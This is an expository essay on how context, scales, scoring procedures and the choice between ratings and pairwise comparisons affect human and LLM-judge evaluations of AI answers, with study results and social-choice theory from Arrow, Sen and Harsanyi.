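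| Qualities of the answers seen | R | F | J | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 50, 60, 100 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 2.3 |
| 0, 10, 20, 40, 100 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.575 | 3.3 |

The same answer is rated a whole point higher because more of the answers rated with it are poor. An answer with a quality of 50 gets 3.0 in the upper set, so anyone who pooled ratings from the two sets would wrongly rank it below the answer with a quality of 40.

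The weight w determines what kind of scale the ratings form. If w is 1, a rating is a linear function of quality, so the ratings form an interval scale within each set, although the unit and zero point change whenever the best or worst item does. If w is 0, a rating is only a rank written as a number. If w is between 0 and 1, the ratings keep the right order within a set but exaggerate differences where items are close together in quality. In the upper set, for example, the rating rises 1.3 points between 0 and 40 and another 0.7 between 40 and 50.

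Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater went further in 2005, proposing that people may have no lasting internal scale. Their relative judgement model explains experiments in which people hear tones of different loudness, give each its number in the series, and learn the correct number after every answer. People's answers lean towards the previous tone and away from the ones before it. Spacing the tones more widely improves accuracy surprisingly little, which is hard to explain if people compare each tone with a standard in memory.

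In the model, people compare each tone with the previous one:

answer = previous correct number + perceived difference / size of one step.

Traces of earlier differences distort the perceived difference, which produces the leaning. Raters of chatbots have no correct number to start from. If they judge in the same way, they must start from their own last grade, so a first grade that is a point too high could raise all the later ones. The order of the grades and the differences between them would be right, but their overall level would be arbitrary, much as with coherent arbitrariness. It is uncertain whether the model applies to chatbot answers, because they differ in many qualities at once, while tones differ in only one.

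LLM judges' decisions also depend on neighbouring items, which matters because developers often put many items in one prompt to save money. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection, but 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance. Part of this gap arises because each proposal appears only once per order, so the proposals left after a good one are slightly worse on average. This can explain at most 3.4 percentage points (1/29), while the measured gap is 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9. The rest probably includes some contrast with the previous proposal, which is the opposite of the leaning in the experiments with tones.

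In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small models grade 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. One student had correctly written that an organism's optimum condition is within its range of tolerance. One model marked this answer correct when it was alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches. Moving items to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of the small models' decisions about short answers like this one and about harmful comments, and 6% to 15% of decisions by four larger models. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items changed far fewer decisions.

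The effect depends on how ambiguous the task is. When the judges inferred star ratings from the text of reviews, a new batch changed the rating of 16% to 21% of reviews but moved only 2.9% to 3.9% across the decision threshold. The usual check on a judge, overall accuracy in separating good items from bad, would have missed the problem on the harder tasks too. Accuracy hardly changed because some items moved up while others moved down.

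Xie and Alanwar explain why small shifts in scores can change so many decisions. Let D be the share of the variance in underlying scores that comes from changing the batch. If the scores are normally distributed and the line is at their median, the share of decisions that change is

arccos(1 − D)/π.

The share of decisions that change rises from 4.5% when D is 1% to 14.4% when D is 10%. It grows roughly with the square root of D, so a judge's sensitivity to context must fall to about a quarter to halve the number of changed decisions. Most of the effect came from the order of the items and the position of each one. But when the same batch was graded in nine different orders and the majority verdict taken, more than half of the changes remained, partly because the other items in the batch stayed the same.

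### The scale and the scoring procedure

An item rated alone still needs a scale. If a judge had a stable sense of quality, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–100 would only multiply its scores by 20. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 graduate students and six LLM judges. All of them rated the same 150 items on three scales. Fractions were allowed, so scores on the 0–5 scale could be as fine-grained as those on the 0–100 scale. The study compared the average human scores with the average LLM scores using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one is consistently higher. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

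These differences are modest and vary by task. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for the MT-Bench conversations, and on the 0–100 scale for a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. So the results are weak grounds for using 0–5 everywhere. They are better evidence of how consistently a judge scores across scales. After rescaling, each judge's scores on the three scales had an average correlation of 0.958 for moral choices but only 0.740 for MT-Bench.

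Random variation explains some of that disagreement. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scored the same response ten times, and at least a fifth of the scores differed from the judge's most frequent one. Scores also cluster on a few values, and different models produce different distributions for the same texts, according to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) notes in its summary of that work that the judges also avoid the ends of the scale.

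When scores bunch at a few favourite values, averages become less reliable, because a small difference in quality can move a score from one favourite value to the next, while a larger difference that falls between two of them leaves the score unchanged. Bunching also makes judges hard to compare. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, note that one judge may use all five grades and another only the top three. A 3 is then the middle grade from the first judge and the lowest the second gives.

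The scoring procedure can matter far more than the range of numbers. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four LLM judges rate AI treatment plans for 16 invented diabetes patients on seven questions, such as dosage and side effects. In one procedure, the judges scored each plan directly from 0 to 100. In the other, they gave 0, 1 or 2 for each point on a list of what a good plan for that patient should cover, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

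Average scores on every question were between 74 and 78 without the list, and ranged from 27 to 66 with it. The drop ranged from 22 points when Nemotron was the judge to 46 when Gemma-4 was. A plan that scored 75 could therefore be typical without the list but exceptional with it.

Changing the unit and zero point can't convert one procedure's scores into the other's, because it would multiply every gap on a given question by the same factor. On every question, the list widened the gap between plans written with reference documents and plans written without them by at least 76%. But on the question about whether patients would stick to the treatment, it shrank the gap between GLM-5's and Qwen-3.5's plans to a tenth of its former size. The list also reversed the order of two systems on all seven questions, moving the judges' scores for Gemma-4's plans from above Qwen-3.5's to below them.

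### Do comparisons escape?

Comparing two answers removes any influence that raises or lowers both equally. Range-frequency theory also predicts that context won't change which of two items in a set looks better, because the higher-quality item has both a higher R and a higher F. But this prediction assumes that each item has one fixed quality, and comparisons have their own context effects.

The simplest context effect is the order of the answers. Asking an LLM judge twice, with the answers swapped, shows whether it favours one position, but if the verdict changes, the test doesn't show which answer is better. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which leading judges had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases.

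Other options can also change the choice between two answers, as Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed with consumer products in 1982. Suppose answer A is accurate but long, and answer B is short but less accurate. Now add answer C, which is longer and slightly less accurate than A, but still more accurate than B. Adding C tends to make more people choose A. Range-frequency theory can't explain a switch from B to A if it applies to overall quality, but it could if people judged length and accuracy separately and then added the results. Showing people only two answers at a time removes the third option, although they may still remember answers from earlier pairs.

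When people compare answers side by side, they can also give weight to qualities they would barely notice in a single answer. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw both preferred the second, while people who assessed one candidate at a time favoured the first, presumably because they couldn't tell whether 1,000 jobs was a lot.

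The comparison seems better informed here, since the extra jobs matter whether or not voters notice them. With chatbots, ratings could be the better guide. A user typically reads one answer, and a formatting difference that decides a close comparison might not affect how useful either answer is. Evaluators who want to predict satisfaction with a single answer then have a reason to prefer ratings, even though the level of the ratings is unstable.

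Many evaluations compare each system with a single reference system instead of comparing the systems with each other, so the results depend on the reference. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of reference affects agreement with human judgements about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why a mediocre reference works well. If two systems differ by 1 in log-odds and the reference is halfway between them, they win 62% and 38% of their comparisons against it. If the reference is 5 above the better system, they win 0.7% and 0.2%. The order is the same, but it would take thousands of comparisons to detect.

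### Grade descriptions and scored examples

Evaluators often try to make ratings more consistent by describing what each grade means. Detailed criteria can help a lot. In the diabetes study, the score gap between plans written with and without reference documents grew on every question when the list of required items was added, from 10–17 points to 20–72. Some of this may be because the documents and the list overlapped. The scoring procedure also changed when the list was added, so the study doesn't show how much the written criteria contributed alone.

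The list did not make the judges more alike. GLM-5 already gave higher scores than Qwen-3.5, and the difference grew on all seven questions. Nemotron's scores varied more than twice as much between repeated runs. Instructions to be strict or lenient also had a larger effect with the list. General descriptions of grades don't stop anchoring either. The judges that lowered their scores after seeing a random earlier score had a description of every band on the scale, from "unacceptable" to "excellent".

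A scored example gives raters something more concrete, but it can also act as an anchor. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that adding one example of a 4-point response to a judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated responses. This does little harm if every rater sees the same example for every item. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) instead picks a random example for each question and shows it to the judge with all four candidate answers. Those four scores share an anchor, so they are comparable with each other, but scores for different questions may not be.

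Reference items, which raters score repeatedly among the new ones, can reveal such shifts, including slower ones that come from months of exposure to better systems. Evaluators need reference items in the middle of the scale as well as at the ends, because those at the ends would fix only the range and could miss changes caused by the mix of other answers. In the example of range-frequency theory, both sets had the same worst and best answers, at 0 and 100, but the rating of the answer worth 40 still moved by a point.

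A simpler way to protect the order is to give the same raters one set that mixes the answers of all systems. The gap between two systems' ratings still depends on the other answers in the set. With w at 0.5, answers worth 40 and 50 get ratings 0.6 points apart if the other answers are worth 0, 10, 20 and 100, but 1.4 points apart if the others are worth 0, 44, 46 and 100.

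## Do ratings and rankings of the same AI answers agree?

If ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree, a direct comparison should favour an answer rated 5 over one rated 4. Researchers have checked this with people and with language models. The two kinds of judgement agree closely in one large dataset, but only a little more often than chance in another.

### Why researchers turned to comparisons

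In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a score to maximise. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and trained the agents to increase the reward it predicted. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

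The team reported choosing comparisons mainly because they had noticed that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. Their experiment on the choice of format could not test this, because the feedback came from a program that knew the true reward and never made mistakes. The program supplied either comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their signs, neither format consistently won.

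Comparisons did not determine the overall level of the rewards, so the team set the average reward to zero. A reward of zero therefore meant roughly average behaviour, whether the robot was usually landing its backflips or usually falling over.

### Two panels and 500 pairs of answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and rankings of chatbot answers agree. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen people rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the two answers in each pair. The researchers combined three people's judgements of each item, then worked out which answer did better in each format. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

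| | First answer wins comparison | Tie | Second answer wins comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer has higher rating | 13.1 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Equal ratings | 12.4 | 13.3 | 15.1 |
| Second answer has higher rating | 6.4 | 9.3 | 14.2 |

Ratings and rankings gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. They would have agreed on about 33% by chance, given each format's overall shares of wins and ties. In 14.2% of pairs, the answer with the higher rating lost the comparison. In the remaining 45%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

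Much of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also found that one person's comparison matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and a single person, so the change of format may well have lowered agreement, but by less than the 59.4% figure suggests.

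GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings and rankings did not match on 58% of 42,000 pairs of answers. On 8.9% of pairs, the ratings favored one answer and the rankings favored the other. Ties in the rankings are hard to interpret because the researchers recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed with the order of the answers. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and rankings did not match on 50% of pairs.

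Bansal and colleagues then tried a third format, in which people saw two answers side by side and rated both from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, the result differed from that of rating each answer alone. Both formats asked for numbers, so the difference between a number and a choice can't be the cause. The researchers attribute the disagreement to people attending to different qualities when they judge an answer alone and when they judge it beside another. A second round of single ratings from new people would show how much of the 58% is noise.

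Their examples support the explanation but don't show a simple rule. In one, people comparing two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while raters marked the denser answer down for being dense and for not following the instructions. In another, raters favoured the denser answer, while people making comparisons favoured accuracy.

The format also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time alone, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers instead, the gains over Alpaca alone were 5.0 percentage points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the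 comparisons model. That small difference could easily be chance, but an evaluator who collected only ratings would have missed the clear advantage of training on comparisons.

### When the same people do both

Ratings and comparisons agree much better in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024). Annotators saw two chatbot answers, rated each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities, and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The difference between the helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. When annotators called one answer much better, its rating was three or four points higher in 93.4% of cases.

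The ratings and rankings agree closely partly because the same people made both judgements, with both answers in view. Someone who has just rated one answer 4 and another 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Like the students who priced wine after seeing an arbitrary number, annotators can be consistent with their earlier ratings even if those ratings were partly arbitrary. Wang and colleagues also dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore better evidence that people can express one opinion in two formats than that separate raters would reach the same opinion.

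Even here, comparisons added information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. On a five-point scale, many unequal answers must get the same grade. The form didn't allow ties, so some of these preferences may have been weak, but annotators picking at random would often have disagreed with each other.

### Which judgements are more consistent?

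The best-matched comparison of the two formats concerns paintings. For *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues recruited 15 experts on Chinese painting, in three panels of five. Each panel rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brushwork and composition. After a two-day rest, the experts compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

The experts agreed more about the order of the paintings when they compared them than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all experts put the paintings in the same order and 0 when they show no agreement, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of panel and quality.

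The experts also used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings that were either 1 or 5, the extreme grades, ranged from 10% to 81%. All of them had studied reference paintings for the different grades beforehand and could look at them again while rating. Some of the range in averages may come from the paintings being rated, since each panel judged a different set.

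Differences in the experts' severity can't explain the lower agreement about order, because Kendall's W uses only each expert's ranking, which stays the same if an expert takes a point off every painting. A more likely cause is that five grades leave many of the 50 paintings tied. Each expert also rated a painting only once for each quality but compared it with about 24 others, so chance errors had more opportunity to cancel out in the comparisons. To make the test fairer, Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to infer a winner or a tie for every pair that the experts had compared. All five experts agreed on 28.7% of pairs using the ratings and 42.4% using direct comparisons.

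The comparisons produced more agreement, but they took about 108 hours of expert time, while the ratings took about seven. In the same time as the comparisons, a panel 15 times as large could have rated every painting, and its average ratings might have produced an equally stable order.

People don't always agree more when they rank answers than when they rate them. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had people judge news summaries written by four AI systems, along with the reference summary for each article. People either rated each summary from 1 to 7 or ranked the five summaries of an article from best to worst. They agreed more on coherence when ranking, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 against 0.22 for rating, but more on repetition when rating, at 0.27 against 0.18 for ranking.

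This seems to be because most of the summaries contained no repetition. Raters could give them all a 7, but people ranking them had to invent an order because the form didn't allow ties. Some annotators complained that this made the summaries hard to rank. Safety tests may have the same problem, since most answers to ordinary questions are equally harmless.

The format mattered less for comparing whole systems. Steen and Markert repeatedly split their data into two halves with no annotators or articles in common and calculated each system's average score in each half. The average correlation between the halves was at least 0.91 for both formats and both qualities. The two formats gave compatible rankings of the systems, so an evaluator who only wanted to know which summariser was best could have used either format.

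Raw preferences can be quite unreliable too. Wang and colleagues measured agreement about the direction and strength of preferences with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.489 at first and rose to 0.878 after they kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear preference. The corresponding figure for helpfulness ratings was 0.791. In this dataset, discarding the judgements that disagreed most had a far larger effect on agreement than the choice between ratings and preferences.

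Agreement also doesn't prove that raters are judging the right thing. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them more assertive, wordy or flattering without trying to improve them. LLM judges changed their verdicts much more often when they compared two answers than when they scored each alone. When two answers were equally good, the judges usually gave them identical scores but seldom called them a tie in a direct comparison, even though ties were allowed. The judges were open models from 2024, so newer ones may be harder to distract. But the result fits Bansal and colleagues' explanation for the inconsistency they found in people's judgements.

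### The right order and the wrong share

A company that only compares an AI system's answers with one another cannot learn how many of them its staff could use without changes, no matter how many comparisons it makes. In the earlier example of five case summaries, the worker accepted three and the LLM judge accepted none, yet they would have agreed on all ten pairs if they had compared the summaries two at a time. Those ten results are compatible with any number of acceptable summaries from none to five.

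Lyu and Thompson show how large this problem is in practice. Workers rated answers on a nine-point scale, where 1 to 3 meant that an answer needed reworking, 4 to 6 that it was useful after edits, and 7 or more that it was acceptable. The median LLM judge ordered pairs of answers the same way as the workers 63.1% of the time, counting each of its ties as half an agreement. It accepted 43.9% of answers, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

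The table shows five of the 33 set-ups. Two of them use the same version of Qwen3.5-9B, which had been trained for this task partly on Lyu and Thompson's data.

| Judge | Accuracy at ordering pairs | Average score compared with workers | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 3.23 lower | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, scoring answers singly | 59.6% | 1.21 higher | about 90% |
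| Qwen3.5-9B, scoring answers together | 65.8% | 0.65 lower | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 0.12 higher | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 0.91 higher | 97.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the first Qwen set-up ordered answers equally well, but their average scores differed by more than four points. Opus's average was close to 4, the score for an answer that needs major edits, while the workers' was almost exactly 7. Llama gave nearly every answer an 8, so it scored the two answers differently in only 5.1% of pairs.

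Of the 33 judge set-ups, 29 gave lower average scores than the workers, and the median set-up's average was 1.18 points lower. Workers accepted most of the sampled answers in 68.7% of 307 occupations, but Opus did so in only one.

A judge chosen for its accuracy at ordering answers can therefore give poor estimates of the share that are acceptable. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose the judge that ordered answers most accurately on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. Its estimates of the acceptable share were wrong by an average of 10.5 percentage points. When they instead chose the judge that estimated the share most accurately, the average error fell to 5.8 points, and accuracy at ordering fell by only 1.8 points.

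The two Qwen set-ups show that a change can make a judge better at ordering answers but make its average scores less useful. When Qwen scored all the answers to a task together, usually five, its ordering accuracy rose by 6.2 points. But the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' averages fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Accuracy also rose and the correlation also fell on a separate set of tasks and workers.

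A likely reason is that Qwen's scores had become little more than ranks within each set. The new prompt included an instruction to rate each answer relative to the others, so the best of five poor answers could get the same score as the best of five good ones. Differences between sets of answers accounted for 38% of the variation in Qwen's scores when it scored answers one at a time, but 18% when it scored them together. The new prompt also had scored examples and fewer questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scoring answers together.

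Only one worker rated each answer, so we can't tell who made a mistake when a worker and a judge disagree. This weakens the evidence about order more than the evidence about level, because random errors in the workers' scores would mostly average out. Averages for individual occupations are much less certain, because many of them are based on few ratings.

The workers could also share a bias. They were online recruits who reported their own experience and imagined how a manager would view each answer. If they tended to overlook errors, a severe judge's standard might be closer to a real manager's. A company that wanted to predict these workers' verdicts would need judges that reproduce their standard, and the results show that these judges don't, though they don't show that the workers' standard is the right one.

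### How to add a level to an order

A few extra questions can turn a ranking into an acceptance rate. Once the five case summaries are ranked, we can ask the worker whether the middle one is usable without edits. If it is, the better ones must be too, and we only need to check the worse ones. Repeating this finds the cutoff in at most three questions, or seven for 100 correctly ranked answers. Real rankings contain mistakes, so an evaluator would need to ask about several answers near the cutoff, but still far fewer than the full set.

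Some comparison forms already let annotators judge how good the answers are, as well as which is better. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both answers in a pair as invalid if they were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. "Chosen" and "rejected" labels can't record that judgement. The researchers left these judgements out of their training data, so a reward model could not learn from the remaining preferences how bad answers had to be to count as invalid.

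The same difference appears in reward models. Wang and colleagues used comparisons in the final stage of training their best model, whose scores on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. Such a score is informative only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Their models trained on ratings predict helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3.

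Lyu and Thompson tried to correct the judges' levels with a sample of workers' ratings. Relabelling each judge's scores to match the workers' removed almost all the difference in averages, but the median error in the share of acceptable answers was still 10.7 percentage points. Scores adjusted to predict an average rating cluster near the middle, so too few reach 7, the threshold for acceptable. When they instead estimated the probability that a worker would accept each answer, the error in the overall share fell to 0.1 points or less. The judges' scores contributed little to this improvement, since giving every answer the same probability, taken from the workers' ratings, did about as well.

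Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats more directly. For each panel and quality, they looked for two paintings at each of grades 2, 3 and 4 whose ratings the experts closely agreed on, to serve as reference points. They used comparisons to order all the paintings and the reference points to tie that order to the five-point scale.

To check the result, they calculated the scores with two statistical methods, one based on the Elo system for rating chess players and the other on a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale. Without the reference paintings, the average difference was 0.28. The choice of method therefore hardly matters once the reference points are in place. But both methods used the same reference points, so their agreement isn't evidence that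 those points are in the right place. If all five experts on a panel were equally lenient, they would agree closely about the reference paintings, and every painting would score too high without any change in the order.

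## Do average scores keep their meaning across people and tasks?

Suppose two people rate chatbots X and Y. The first gives X a 9 and Y a 5, and the second gives X a 5 and Y a 7, so X wins by 14 points to 12. Suppose also that each person's scores form a perfect interval scale, whose unit and zero point are arbitrary. We can then replace each of the second person's scores, u, with 3u − 10. X's score from that person stays at 5 and Y's rises to 11, so Y wins by 16 points to 14.

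Neither person has changed their mind. Subtracting 10 didn't affect the comparison, because it lowered both totals equally. But multiplying by 3 turned the second person's gap of 2 into 6, which outweighs the first person's gap of 4. Before adding the scores, we need to know how many of one person's points equal one of the other's, and the ratings don't contain that information. If different people had rated each chatbot, we would also need to know how their zero points compare.

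### Arrow's theorem with numbers

A cleverer rule than addition does not solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. It puts the options in a complete and transitive order.
3. If everyone prefers X to Y, it ranks X above Y.
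4. Its order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of Z.
5. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting, for example, breaks the second condition. If three people rank chatbots X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, two of them prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's are consistent.

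Ratings carry more information than rankings, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result also holds for cardinal utilities if we can't compare them between people. The fourth condition lets us use only the two scores that each person gives X and Y. By changing the unit and zero point, we can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order, such as 9 and 5 into 1 and 0. This leaves only the order, which rankings already give us.

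Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, consider comparisons between people the most promising escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out what different kinds of comparison permit:

| What people's scales share | Changes that preserve the information | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | au + b, with a different a and b for each person | None that meets all five conditions |
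| The unit | au + b, with the same a for everyone | Add up the scores |
| Levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Judge each option by its lowest score |
| A zero point | Any increasing function that keeps zero in place, which may differ between people | Count the people whose score is below zero |

The last rule resembles counting the share of acceptable answers, with zero as the line that everyone must put in the same place.

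Even if people's scales match, we don't have to add up the scores. Blackorby and Bossert describe a family of rules that instead add up −e^(−γu) for each score u. When γ is close to zero, the ranking is almost the same as the one from adding scores. When γ is very large, the ranking depends almost entirely on each option's lowest score. Suppose two people give one chatbot 9 and 3, and another 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, 12 against 11, but the second wins when γ is 0.2. Anyone who averages scores is therefore assuming that an extra point counts as much for a satisfied user as for a dissatisfied one, which is a judgement about fairness that better measurement can't settle.

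### Harsanyi's case for adding

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. We can apply it to a company choosing a chatbot for its users, each of whom may get good or bad answers. Harsanyi's theorem needs three assumptions:

1. Each user's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The company's preferences satisfy them too.
3. If every user is indifferent between two gambles, so is the company.

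It follows that the company's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities:

W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + βₙUₙ + c.

The third assumption implies that W depends only on the users' utilities. The first two imply that a coin flip between two gambles has a utility halfway between the utilities of the gambles, both for each user and for the company. So whenever every user's utility is halfway between its values for two gambles, W must also be halfway between its values for those gambles. W is therefore a weighted sum of the users' utilities plus a constant.

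The theorem doesn't determine which weights the company should use. If we triple the second person's scores in the opening example and divide that person's weight by three, W ranks the chatbots as before. Equal weights therefore have no particular meaning until someone has decided how one person's units compare with another's.

Harsanyi took the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's welfare. Sen objected that von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers represent preferences between gambles and need not measure welfare. The economist John Weymark later formalised this objection.

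The objection matters in practice because the two kinds of sum can rank the same options differently. For three editors like the one in the earlier example, a rough draft would score 0 and a polished one 1, while a usable draft would score 0.5 by strength of preference and 0.8 by choices between gambles. One chatbot writes polished drafts for two editors and a rough one for the third, while another writes usable drafts for all three. The first has the higher total strength of preference, 2 against 1.5, but the second has the higher total utility from gambles, 2.4 against 2. If welfare is strength of preference, Harsanyi's sum is higher for the chatbot that provides less welfare.

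A defender of Harsanyi could reply that utility from gambles is the right measure of welfare, but would need to argue for that separately. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) agrees that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it settles the normative question. Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If users disagree about how often a chatbot will fail, respecting all their preferences can conflict with maximising any expected utility.

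### Ratings of GPT-3's stories

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) uses this theory to examine how researchers compare systems that write text. Researchers usually collected ratings and ranked the systems by their averages, which treats each system as a gamble and its average rating as an expected utility. In an earlier survey cited in the paper, 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the grades as equally spaced, and only one justified doing so.

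Averages can mislead even when the grades are equally spaced, because raters have to round. Suppose a person values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds each value up to a whole grade. System X always writes texts worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X is better on average, 3.0 against 2.6, but Y has the higher mean grade, 3.5 against 3. If r is the amount that rounding adds to a text's value, averaging reverses a preference for X whenever

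mean value of X − mean value of Y < mean r for Y − mean r for X.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.9. Since r is always less than 1, a reversal requires the two systems to be less than one grade apart. Gaps this small are common when a new system only slightly improves on an old one. But if each system's texts are spread smoothly over several grades, rounding adds about half a grade to both and does little harm. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which don't require rounding, although raters who favour round numbers will still round some scores.

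Continuous scales don't make people's scores comparable, because one person may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier proved in 2003 that we can average different people's expected utilities if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the score for each. Fixing these two scores means we can't rescale a person's utility u, because au + b equals u at both outcomes only if a is 1 and b is 0.

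Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this condition could hold for machine translation, where evaluators can show every rater a correct and an incorrect translation. Since 2017, the WMT translation competition has used a continuous scale and shown raters correct translations. But good stories differ too much for any one to serve as the best possible story.

Giving everyone's scale the same endpoints also treats the difference between the worst and best outcomes as equally important to each person. A tourist reading a menu and a patient reading a prescription may agree on which translations are perfect and which are useless, but the patient has more at stake. Boutilier's condition makes their scores comparable only by ignoring this difference in stakes.

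Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people about whole systems instead. Each person reads several texts from two systems and states the chance, from 0% to 100%, that one system is the better writer. The researchers average these answers and test whether the average differs from 50%. People can decide how much a few terrible texts matter, which they can't do when they compare individual texts. A system might win most comparisons and still be the worse choice because it occasionally fails badly.

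The researchers tested the method by having 90 crowdworkers read five stories from a human source and five from each of four sizes of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. From smallest to largest, the models were ada, babbage, curie and davinci. They are long obsolete, but the test was of the evaluation methods. The crowdworkers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and said which systems were probably better. The researchers expected them to prefer each model to the next smaller one, to prefer the human stories to ada's, and to have no preference between the human stories and davinci's.

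| First and second system | Expected preference | Average stated chance that the first is better | First system's mean rating minus the second's |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada, human | Human | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| babbage, ada | babbage | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| curie, babbage | curie | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci, curie | davinci | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| human, davinci | None | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

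The new method matched all five expectations, while the ratings matched only two. The ratings showed no significant difference between three neighbouring sizes of GPT-3, and they scored davinci's stories above the human-written ones.

The experiment favours the new method, but less strongly than a score of five to two suggests. The score depends partly on the researchers' choice of a 10% significance level. At the more common 5% level, the new method would match four expectations and the ratings three, because the stated chances would no longer show a significant preference for human stories over ada's, and the ratings would no longer show one for davinci's over the human stories. The expectations are also uncertain. The last one rests on earlier evidence that people couldn't tell human text from davinci's, but people might still like one more than the other.

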